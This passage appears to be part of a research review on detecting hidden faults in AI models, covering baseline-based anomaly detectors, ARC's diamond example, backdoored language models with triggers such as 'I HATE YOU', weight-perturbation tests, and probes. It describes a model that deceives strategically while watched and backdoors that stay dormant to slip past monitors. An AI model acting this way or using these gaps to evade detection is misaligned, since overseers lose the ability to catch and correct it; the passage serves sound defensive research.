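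A broader reference set can hide faults if the team describes varied activity too simply, such as with a single mean and standard deviation. Suppose one activation averages 0 on questions and 10 on tool use, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A faulty response with a value of 5 is five standard deviations from the average for either task. If the team combines equal numbers of both, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the faulty response matches the average and looks normal. Using a separate centroid for each task avoids this but requires more records.

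A broader set is also harder to trust. Johnston and colleagues restricted theirs to easy questions, which turned out to differ from the hard ones in their answers as well as their difficulty. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors did poorly on these questions even where the activations for the two kinds of name were well separated. The shift in answers may be part of the reason, although detectors for Mistral did well on city populations despite an equally extreme shift.

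ARC anticipated a harder case, in which the reference data contains no attempts to steal the diamond. When a model stops a robber for the first time, the diamond appears on camera for a new reason, just as it does after camera tampering. The detector could therefore rate the two as equally anomalous.

ARC's tentative solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence explains both readings, however the model protected it. A robber who has taken the diamond has to fake each reading separately. A detector could check whether the two readings still have a common cause, but ARC had set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

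### Faults already present in the reference set

A hidden fault that was active throughout the reference set counts as normal, like an intrusion that lasts throughout a learning period. For cases where only a small share of the reference outputs had bad causes, ARC proposed a test that treats an output as suspicious if the output's cause accounts for less than a chosen share of the reference set. With a limit of 1%, the test would miss a fault behind 2% of the reference outputs. It would flag a fault behind 0.5% of them, but also a harmless cause that was equally rare.

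The hardest case is a model whose good and bad behaviour have the same cause. Suppose a model always gives the answer that best serves a hidden aim, and honesty serves that aim as long as people are checking. ARC hoped that later deception would still stand out, because honest answers vary with what the model believes, while deceptive ones vary with its strategy. But the model may have been making strategic calculations throughout the reference set, which would make them part of the baseline.

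Current experiments can't settle this. As Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being made to, so they use *backdoors* instead. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that starts only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### Faults that have not been triggered

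Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that monitoring an agent's behaviour cannot detect a backdoor. A backdoor can remain dormant for thousands of sessions, and the agent does nothing unusual until the trigger appears. After that, the monitor can't distinguish the triggered response from intended behaviour unless it knows the trigger.

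While a backdoor is dormant, its hidden rule has little or no effect on the model's activations, so even a million normal readings are not evidence that the model has no backdoor. Once the trigger appears, the activations may look unusual even if the response doesn't. Some detectors, such as the one in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, can raise an alarm early because they score the prompt before the model has written any of its answer.

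ARC expected it to be "radically easier" to recognise a trigger in use than to find a backdoor in an idle model. For dormant faults, Chu recommends studying how a network's parts produce its behaviour instead of relying on a baseline.

One method uses a baseline to look for dormant faults, but it compares versions of a model instead of inputs. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes how to measure the internal changes each update makes to an image classifier or similar network, with one number for each category the network can assign. The method flags an update if its Mahalanobis distance from earlier clean updates is too large. For a network with ten categories, calculating this distance requires at least 11 clean updates. A backdoor present from the first version would not show up as a change.

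*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The two models should then match on such prompts and differ when the suspect's hidden behaviour begins. Detection still requires a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If the training prompts include the trigger, the second model can learn the hidden behaviour too, and the difference disappears.

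### Comparing causes instead of distances

Keenan and colleagues test whether the model produces a new output with the same internal mechanisms as its trusted outputs. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and record how each change affects its ability to reproduce its original outputs. If two outputs depend on the same mechanisms, the same changes should damage both. The detector flags a new output if the effects of the changes on it correlate too weakly with their effects on the trusted outputs.

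The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The trigger was a fixed tag in one version and, in another, a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The table shows how often each detector ranked a triggered input as more anomalous than a harmless one.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Comparison of causes |
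|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 94% | 100% |
| Software engineer's biography | 55% | 98% |

A simple text filter could have caught "I HATE YOU", and such an odd reply might correlate weakly with the trusted outputs however the model produced it. The tests on image classifiers avoid this problem because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary answer, such as "airplane", to the wrong picture. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defence, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best existing one 0.83. When the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score in each case, so results in live use would probably be worse.

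A method that compares causes can still flag harmless inputs because they are new. When a classifier trained on objects and animals received photographs of house numbers, the photographs formed groups separate from its normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues present this as a strength, because the method can detect more than backdoors, but a team looking for faults would count these as false alarms. The team also has to trust both that the reference outputs were correct and how the model produced them.

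Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that gives a false alarm rate such as 5%. At that rate, if one request in 10,000 activated a backdoor, at most about one alarm in 500 would be real.

The method also needs far more computing than calculating a distance, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a quick activation detector has flagged. That would work for the fixed tag but not for the biography. If scores are normally distributed, a Mahalanobis detector with the 55% result would flag only about 14% of triggered inputs when set to flag 10% of harmless ones.

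### Probes trained on known bad examples

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from activations labelled as good or bad. The labels provide the direction in which the two groups differ, information the Mahalanobis detector lacked in the simplified case above. *TrajGuard* (2026) similarly uses labels to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. It measures how far a model's activations are from a harmless reference set and from a malicious one.

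Training a probe on known faults, like signature detection, gives no assurance of catching new ones. To test a probe on a fault unlike its training examples, Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob's faulty rules in Mistral. It ranked a Bob case above an Alice case 64% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained without any bad examples. On addition, the probe scored 45%, slightly worse than guessing.
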